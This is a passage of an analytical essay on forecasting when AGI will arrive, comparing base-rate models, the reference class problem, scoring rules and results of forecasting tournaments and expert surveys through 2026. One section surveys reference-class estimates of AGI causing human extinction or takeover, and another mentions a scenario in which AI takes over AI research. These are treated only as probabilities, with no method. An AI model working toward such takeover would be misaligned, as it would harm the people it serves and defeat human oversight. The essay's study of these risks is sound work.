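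| What is counted | Cases | Exposure so far | Chance, 2027 to 2036 | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI systems (Laplace's rule) | 0 | 70 years | 12% | Even odds of success in the first year |
| AGI systems (Davidson, calendar years) | 0 | 70 years | 2.6% | A 1/300 chance in the first year |
| Economic transformations (Erdil) | 2 | 26.4 doublings of output | 3.7% | Every doubling carries the same risk |
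| Economic transformations (Davidson's weighting) | 2 | 260 weighted years | 7% | Risk follows technological progress |
| Species with human-level intelligence | 1 | Over 4 billion years | None | Nobody could have observed a failure |
| AI insights | Dozens | 81 years | 2.5% | AGI may need an enormous number of insights |
| Mathematical conjectures | Dozens | Years each stayed open | 5.7% | Building AGI is like proving a theorem |
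| Ambitious technologies, successes only | 11 | 860 years | 12% | The list leaves out no failures |
| The same, with 17 hypothetical failures | 11 | 2,560 years | 4.2% | The guess of 17 is about right |

Human evolution gives no rate per year of research. The other forecasts differ by a factor of about five, less than one might expect from such different evidence.

One reason is that several of the methods use nearly the same formula. When the period ahead is short compared with the record, the chance of success is roughly

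exponent × (exposure to come / exposure so far)

Laplace's rule has an exponent of 1 and a record of about 70 years, giving 10/70, or 14%, though the exact figure is lower because the formula is approximate. Davidson's model also has an exponent of 1, but it adds 300 imaginary years to the record, giving 10/370. Erdil uses an exponent of 2, for his two transitions, and expects half a doubling in the next ten years, after 26.4 doublings so far. The insight model has an exponent of 0.22 and a record of 81 years. In all four, the next decade adds little to a long record, so none can give a high forecast. Someone who thinks the next decade will contain as much relevant effort as all of history would reject all four.

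### What the disagreement comes from

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| What varies | What stays the same | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in a small count | Two transitions, measured in doublings | 0.5% to 13% |
| Unit of exposure | The same two transitions | 0.001% to 50% |
| Supposedly neutral prior | Seventy calendar years without AGI | 0% to 12% |
| Reference class | Davidson's formula and calendar years | 2.6% to 5.6% |

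The first row uses the 95% Poisson limits for two events. More cases would reliably reduce only this kind of disagreement. They might also help a forecaster choose a unit, since the very different lengths of the hunting and farming eras are already evidence against using calendar years. But no amount of data about farming and industry would show that AGI belongs in the same reference class.

Davidson's figures understate the importance of the reference class, making it look like the least influential choice. His four classes give first-trial probabilities between 1/300 and 1/100, if we treat his upper limits as estimates. Yet within one class, ambitious technologies, he considers both 1/300 and 1/50 reasonable. The classes give similar results partly because he used judgement to turn each into a number, and he had a rough idea of which numbers were believable.

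### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the underlying difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Everything belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. For example, an insurer might want to know whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. The insurer will get one answer from records of fifty-year-old Englishmen and another from records of people with tuberculosis.

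The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, if the records include enough of them.

The advice fails when the classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo with a thousand spectators, of whom only ten paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the spectators, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (The numbers in this version accidentally give Alfred away. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody who is both must have paid, and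 that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would work.)

Reichenbach thought that in such a case one should collect statistics on the overlap. For AGI, the overlap would be technologies that a serious research field set out to build and that would transform the economy. There are few of these, and people disagree about which ones qualify.

Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't settle which class to use for AGI. The narrowest class is attempts to build AGI, which contains one unfinished attempt. Ambitious technologies form a wider class, but nobody has a complete list that includes the failures. The best statistics are about mathematical conjectures, but AGI isn't one. A class that contained both, such as "hard intellectual goals", would be so broad that the conjectures would be a poor sample of it. Reichenbach also didn't say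 how many cases make statistics reliable. A forecaster who required at least two would use economic transformations, while one who required at least thirty would have to use a class less like AGI.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for the view that probabilities are frequencies and for its main rivals too. Someone who regards a probability as a degree of belief, for instance, still has to decide which evidence should determine it. Hájek suggests that conditional probability is the basic kind. John Smith has one chance of reaching 61 *given* that he is English and fifty, and another *given* that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. Similarly, AGI can have one probability given that it is a research goal and another given that it would transform the economy. This removes the contradiction, but anyone deciding what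 to do about AGI still needs to know which condition to use.

### Is it really a problem?

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In his view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which picks out some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Even the 1/6 probability of rolling a given number on a die depends on ignoring exactly how somebody throws it. An event therefore has no true probability that the right reference class would reveal.

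According to Höltgen, a method is useful if it has *calibration*, which means that its predictions for a set of events add up to the number of events that happen. A method that gives each of a hundred days a 30% chance of rain is calibrated on those days if it rains on thirty of them. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, so people should choose one they expect to be calibrated on the events they care about. For example, a doctor who treats mostly smokers and an insurer who covers a whole country can reasonably give the same man different risks.

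This answer is convincing for doctors and insurers because they make thousands of predictions. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for with only a few predictions about particularly grave events. His formula implies that if a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average, at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 predictions would make the error look smaller than 0.05. For samples of five, the limit is 95%, so five good results would provide almost no reassurance.

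He adds that a method with a good record still deserves some trust on a single prediction. But an AGI forecaster would have to decide whether that record should cover new technologies, economic growth or scientific discoveries, which is again a choice of reference class.

Roth and Tolbert reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that two hospital models fit all the available statistics, but one gives a thousand patients a 30% chance of returning within twelve weeks and the other gives the same patients 10%. If the hospital finds that 120 of them return, the first model is clearly wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. Two good models therefore can't keep disagreeing about a large share of patients, because the hospital can test both models on the patients they disagree about. Roth and Tolbert say that the problem remains for a single individual. It also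 remains for the first AGI, which is a single event.

### Size against similarity

*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay about statistical evidence in court, proposes using model selection theory to help choose a reference class. Statisticians use this theory to decide whether a more detailed model predicts well enough to justify its extra detail. The members of a narrow class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the frequency estimated from them is less certain.

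A simple formula makes this trade-off visible. Let *k* be the number of cases in the class, and let *t* measure how different the class may be from AGI. The uncertainty in the natural logarithm of AGI's rate is then roughly

√(1/*k* + *t*²)

The first term is the error from a small count and shrinks as cases accumulate. The second is the error from using the wrong kind of event and doesn't depend on *k*. Multiplying the result by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives the factor by which the rate could be too high or too low, with 95% confidence. The values of *t* in the table are only illustrative.

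| Cases | Close class (*t* = 0.5) | Middling class (*t* = 1) | Distant class (*t* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 34 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 26 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Unlimited | 3 | 7 | 19 |

Two close cases leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about 5 either way, while a hundred distant ones leave it uncertain by a factor of about 19. Even one close case narrows the estimate more than any number of distant ones. Nearly everything a forecaster can learn from a distant class comes from its first ten cases, so someone interested in AGI would waste their time by spending months extending a list of conjectures.

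The formula understates the uncertainty when there are only one or two cases, and it doesn't work when there are none. More importantly, nobody can measure *t* without knowing how often AGI systems arise, so two people who disagree about whether farming and industry are a close class or a distant one will also disagree about which row and column to use.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives a good example of a large sample that is too far from its target. Researchers collected more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how rarely such attacks occur. Extending it to the whole human population gives terrorism a 3 in a billion chance of causing human extinction within fifty years. But the data cover attacks across three factors of ten in size, and the extrapolation goes another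 seven beyond them. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. Another 13,000 ordinary attacks would hardly help.

### The case against using any class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that every available reference class is too distant. They mainly criticize estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but part of their argument applies to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

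Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a uniquely correct reference class, and that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. A past frequency is a good guide if the process behind the past events resembles the one behind the next. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough to set a price. Wars and revolutions are harder to predict, and extinction caused by AI is much less like anything that has happened. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. In their view, none of these comparisons is evidence about whether people can develop superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

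They object to relying on such forecasts in government, though not in academic work, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would burden particular companies and researchers. An insurer can justify a high premium by pointing to thousands of crashes, but a minister who cited two economic transformations would be asking people to accept a comparison they could reasonably reject.

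The sceptic believes that *t* in the formula is very large. At *t* = 3, an estimated rate of one AGI per 300 years could be as low as one per 100,000 years or higher than one a year. A forecaster who agrees with the sceptic should stop quoting the 1/300.

The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is more optimistic about forecasting unusual events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of a possible Greek exit from the euro, which seemed unique in 2015 because no country had left before. Tetlock points out that it also belonged to the class of failed negotiations, the narrower class of countries withdrawing from international agreements, and the still narrower class of forced currency conversions. He thinks even the collapse of the Soviet Union can be treated this way.

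Tetlock is right that an event can be the first of its kind and still belong to a useful class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than a country leaving a currency. The evidence also differs, because Greece's negotiators were much like those in earlier crises, whereas it is hard to say what AI researchers have in common with the first farmers.

Other forecasters defend using numbers even without a good reference class. A politician who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but listeners can't tell whether she means one in a hundred or one in a million. Numbers can also show how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion.

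This reply is a good argument for stating a probability, but a weaker one for getting it from a reference class. The forecasters who raised their estimates for Ukraine were following the news, not counting past invasions. The reply also doesn't address the complaint about legitimacy, because stating a guess clearly doesn't add any evidence for it.

Past events do provide some information about when AGI will arrive. Decades of failure to build it are strong evidence against a high annual chance of success, and this evidence doesn't depend on any analogy to farming. But it can't settle whether the chance for the next decade is 3% or 12%, so a policy that is sensible only at the higher number needs some other justification.

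### How far the classes can spread

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected dozens of reference-class estimates that might bear on whether AGI would cause human extinction by 2070, without first deciding what answer was plausible. Depending on how he interpreted and combined them, he got starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The highest estimates come from what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of large animals died out after people arrived. If AGI is to humans as humans were to mammoths, this suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But Freitas-Groff points out that other intelligent animals have not, as far as he knows, wiped out any species. Averaging the same extinctions over the eight species of great ape, including humans, gives 6.25% of large animal species eliminated per great ape species. Averaging them over about 450 species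 of primate gives 0.11%.

Past inventions give a different range. Freitas-Groff listed technologies that might have seemed capable of ending humanity when they were new, none of which did. With a Jeffreys prior, he estimates a 5% chance if he counts broad categories of invention and a 0.6% chance if he counts each invention separately. The higher estimate is more appropriate if similar inventions are really one case.

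Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from, but still finds the exercise informative because it shows which comparison a person has to rely on. In his collection, only the fate of large animals supports a chance of extinction well into double digits. Somebody who gives a number that high should therefore be able to explain why AGI resembles humans more than it resembles the other great apes, or else produce another kind of evidence.

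### Averages, ranges and starting points

One remedy is to average over the classes. For the arrival of AGI, the method of averaging makes little difference. The eight forecasts in the first table have an ordinary average of 6.2% and a geometric mean (the eighth root of their product) of 5.3%. The method matters much more for extinction, where Freitas-Groff's weighted average for a fifty-year period is 3.75% but his geometric mean, calculated from odds, is 0.03%.

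The better average depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. If he thinks one of the classes is right but doesn't know which, he should use the ordinary average. A one-in-ten chance that the mammoths are the right comparison then adds five percentage points to the average, however small the other estimates are. If he thinks each class is a rough measurement of the same rate, the geometric mean makes more sense, because a single high measurement shouldn't dominate.

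The weights are also a matter of judgement. Epoch AI found that averages of AGI models are sensitive to the weights and even more to the method of averaging. Its weighted average probability of AGI by 2100 is 54%, far above the 15% to 21% from the three models based on past frequencies, mostly because its staff gave half the weight to Cotra's compute-based model, whose estimate is 78%. Averaging can't correct an error that the models share, such as treating the next decade as a small part of a long record.

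Another remedy is to give a range. Höltgen suggests imprecise predictions for cases where methods disagree, and Davidson's range of 1% to 18% by 2036 reflects the uncertainty better than his central 8%. But a range may not be enough to decide what to do. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a small nuisance and getting caught in the rain without one is three times as bad, so you should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%. A forecast of 10% to 40% leaves the decision open. Someone who always prepares for the worst could carry an umbrella whenever rain is possible, but for AI that might mean accepting very expensive precautions against every conceivable danger.

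For economic transformations, a range that included every proposed unit of exposure would be too wide to be useful. Forecasters can narrow it by rejecting some units, but that requires the same judgement as choosing a single number.

Freitas-Groff recommends starting a discussion with a base rate and then updating it on further evidence. By the method Erdil applied to his 14%, a forecaster needs evidence that favours AGI within ten years by a factor of about 7 to move from 12% to even odds, or about 37 to move from 2.6%. Evidence with a factor of 100 would raise the two starting points to 93% and 73%, so strong evidence makes the choice of reference class less important.

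This is the best use of a base rate, but the final estimate then depends mostly on how the forecaster judges the evidence, and people are bad at judging evidence about unlikely events. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers mentioned the odds of some very unlikely events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. A starting number can also sway people's answers, so a forecaster who begins with 2.6% may stay too close to it even when the evidence justifies a large change.

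## How base-rate forecasts of AI have fared

Nobody can yet compare a base-rate forecast of AGI with the outcome, and even then one outcome won't settle which forecasting method is better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gives it 8%, as Davidson does. If AGI arrives by then, the first forecaster will have given the outcome about six times as much probability as the second (50/8). By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted them equally should then be 86% confident in the first. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the second forecaster will have given the outcome only about 1.8 times as much probability as the first (92/50), so the observer should be just 65% confident in the second.

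With several such cases, we could tell fairly quickly which forecaster was more accurate. If both had made the same forecasts about five unrelated technologies as they did about AGI, and none had arrived, the odds in favour of the cautious forecaster would be about 21 to 1. But the first AGI can arrive only once, so it provides only one case.

When two forecasts both give an event a low probability, its failure to occur is even weaker evidence about which forecast was better, as Scott Alexander argues in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, its absence favours the first by only 99 to 97, or about 1.02 to 1.

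### Scoring rare events

Forecasters usually earn trust through their scores on many questions. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to expose someone who exaggerates rare events, using the logarithmic or Brier score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never gives a number below 1%. For a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts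 under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

To see why, let ε be the lowest probability the second forecaster will give. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below this. On those events, the expected logarithmic scores differ by an amount proportional to ε, so the average difference over all events is proportional to ε². Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). The difference is detectable only when *N* is around 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million if ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score, the average difference is proportional to ε³, and *N* has to be around 1/ε⁶.

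These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally and mostly cancel out. Under the same assumptions, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough with the logarithmic score, including about a thousand on events with a true probability below 1%. That is far fewer than 100 million, but far more than anyone will ask about new technologies.

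The problem is also smaller for the arrival of AGI than for human extinction, because most base-rate forecasts of AGI are well above one in a million. If a forecaster gave each of fifty technologies a 10% chance when the true chance was 1%, they would expect five successes and would probably see one or none. But it would be hard to find fifty technologies similar enough to AGI for the result to be relevant.

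Narayanan and Kapoor also caution that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. We wouldn't believe someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year, for example, even if he had an excellent record on elections. They are more optimistic about forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because these are neither unique nor rare. A forecaster who has done well on past milestones therefore deserves some trust on the next.

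### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of this kind began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 80 *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They worked in teams for four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

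By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
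| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models led to all four. If the four outcomes together are only as informative as one typical outcome, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

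The experts' advantage did not extend to climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

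The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule is close to a pure outside view, so its success is some evidence for using base rates. It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. But its forecasts of the AI benchmarks would have been very poor.

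None of these results tests an estimate of how often AGI arises. Neither Davidson's model nor a count of economic transformations yields a prediction about MATH scores. A forecaster could have missed all four AI outcomes and still be right that AGI is a century away, if high scores on exams and mathematics problems turn out to be largely unrelated to AGI.

### Were base rates to blame?

One could easily conclude that the superforecasters underestimated AI because they trusted base rates too much. The reasons they gave only partly support this.

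Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects the teams' written arguments about the date of AGI, future computing power and the risk of catastrophe. Some argued from the historical record. One team noted that the idea of AI had been around for about 75 years, during which many optimistic predictions had failed, and others mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil's mistaken forecasts. But many of the arguments for a late date were about how AI works. Teams wrote that bigger models might stop improving, that developers might run out of training data, and that the last 5% of the problem might be much harder than the first 95%, as it seemed to be for driverless cars. Anyone who underestimated AI for these reasons erred in their inside-view reasoning.

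Teams also used track records to argue for early dates. One team pointed out that machine learning researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected. A forecaster who used past AI predictions as the reference class could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which decades they included.

These arguments all concern long-range questions, so they don't explain why the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance. According to Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, who took part, had the impression that many superforecasters saw recent progress as a repeat of earlier AI hype. If he is right, they were using base-rate reasoning, with past disappointments as the reference class.

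In a 2023 follow-up, eleven people sceptical of catastrophe from AI, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks debating eleven people who were worried about it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Even so, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median for the worried group was 88%. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2100 is only 20%, so the sceptics can't have been relying mainly on the past failure to develop AGI.

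The forecasts in the next table support the same conclusion. The superforecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The other rows come from Epoch AI's 2023 review and use various definitions of AGI or transformative AI.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra's biological anchors model | 8% | 47% | 78% |
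| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 28% | 60% | 89% |

The superforecasters' forecast was below that of Davidson's base-rate model for 2030 but far above it for 2100. Something other than the base rate must have lowered their near-term forecast, most likely a judgement that the AI of 2022 was still far from advanced AI. Part of the gap may also arise because the question depends on Bostrom agreeing that a new system qualifies, which might take him a while.

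Superforecasters' answers changed a lot with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the question defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They also gave a median 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a median 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. These two medians are inconsistent, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Hadshar adds that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy on short-range political and economic questions extends to technical subjects or distant dates.

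### From the outside view to the inside view

In Epoch AI's review, staff on average split their trust almost evenly between the two approaches, giving 47% to the three models that use past frequencies. But individual members differed widely. One gave Davidson's model 50% and Cotra's 42%, while another gave them 8% and 83%.

The review treats these models as starting points and separately lists the overall judgements forecasters made after considering everything they knew. The weighted average of the models is a 27% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050, while the average of the overall judgements is 57%. Epoch AI suspects that most of these forecasters were reasoning from recent progress in machine learning and trends in research.

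Epoch AI put the most trust, 40%, in Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen for their strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight of its members forecast when an AI could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, which requires it to be indistinguishable from a very capable person with access to experts. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the team's expected dates became much earlier. Epoch AI attributed much of this change to members moving away from outside-view models and towards inside-view ones.

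OpenAI released ChatGPT during those four months, which may have contributed to the forecasters' decision to abandon the method. Their decision deserves notice because they are good forecasters, but it did not follow from any failed prediction about AGI.

### One year ahead

By the end of 2024, many forecasters were thinking mainly about the details of current AI. That winter, 421 of them predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

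| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
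| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially for FrontierMath, though some respondents had the benefit of seeing OpenAI's o3 model raise the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was still open. The revenue forecast was much too low. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

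The comparison with 2022 seems to favour the inside view, but the forecasts differed in more than method. The tournament's participants had to forecast almost three years ahead, while the survey's participants had to forecast only one year ahead. The survey also attracted people who already expected rapid progress, so a different group using the same arguments might have done worse.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted one-year milestones about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So we can't use even a good record on these milestones to decide whose AGI date to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risks.

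People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. Erdil's count of economic transformations gave a median wait of well over a century, though he has since argued for several decades. He differs from Lifland mainly in thinking that benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, which no benchmark result can settle.

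### The forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI laboratories. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

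One of those forecasts may already be out of date. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions chosen in 2000. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and if Alpöge's proof of it with Claude holds up, this happened about a year after the report came out. A 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is only about 6% a year, so such an early success would suggest that the experts had expected slower progress. But it would be only one event, and one that they considered likely by 2040.

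Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked about a strict form of AGI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Half of 80% gives the experts roughly a 40% chance by 2050, about twice Davidson's central estimate for the whole period to 2100.

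The superforecasters' date is now slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022, the superforecasters put a different, less demanding milestone in 2060, fourteen years later than the experts did. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies much more on the inside view. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its model extrapolates *time horizons*, which the evaluation organisation METR measures by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's expected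 dates have become slightly earlier, and that it feels more confident because its model and evidence have improved.

That model depends on time horizons, which have become difficult to measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the best models had reached about that level. Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would have to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder needs and how much longer AGI would take after that.

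Inside-view forecasts have also erred by expecting progress too soon. Progress has been slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved six years closer during 2022, reaching 2028 by October. In July 2026, after almost four years of rapid progress, it was still 2028 (August), while the median for a more demanding kind of AGI had moved from 2040 to October 2032.

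Some inside-view forecasters had also considered an early arrival quite possible. From the published forecasts, Epoch AI estimated that Samotsvety gave AGI a 10% chance by 2024 and Metaculus gave it 10% by 2025. Under a strict definition, AGI had not arrived by either date. This counts only slightly against the forecasts, since each gave a 90% chance to what happened. Even compared with a forecaster who had ruled out AGI by then, the likelihood ratio against either forecast is only about 1.1 to 1.

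The tournament's question on whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists closes in 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, although only five experts answered. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.
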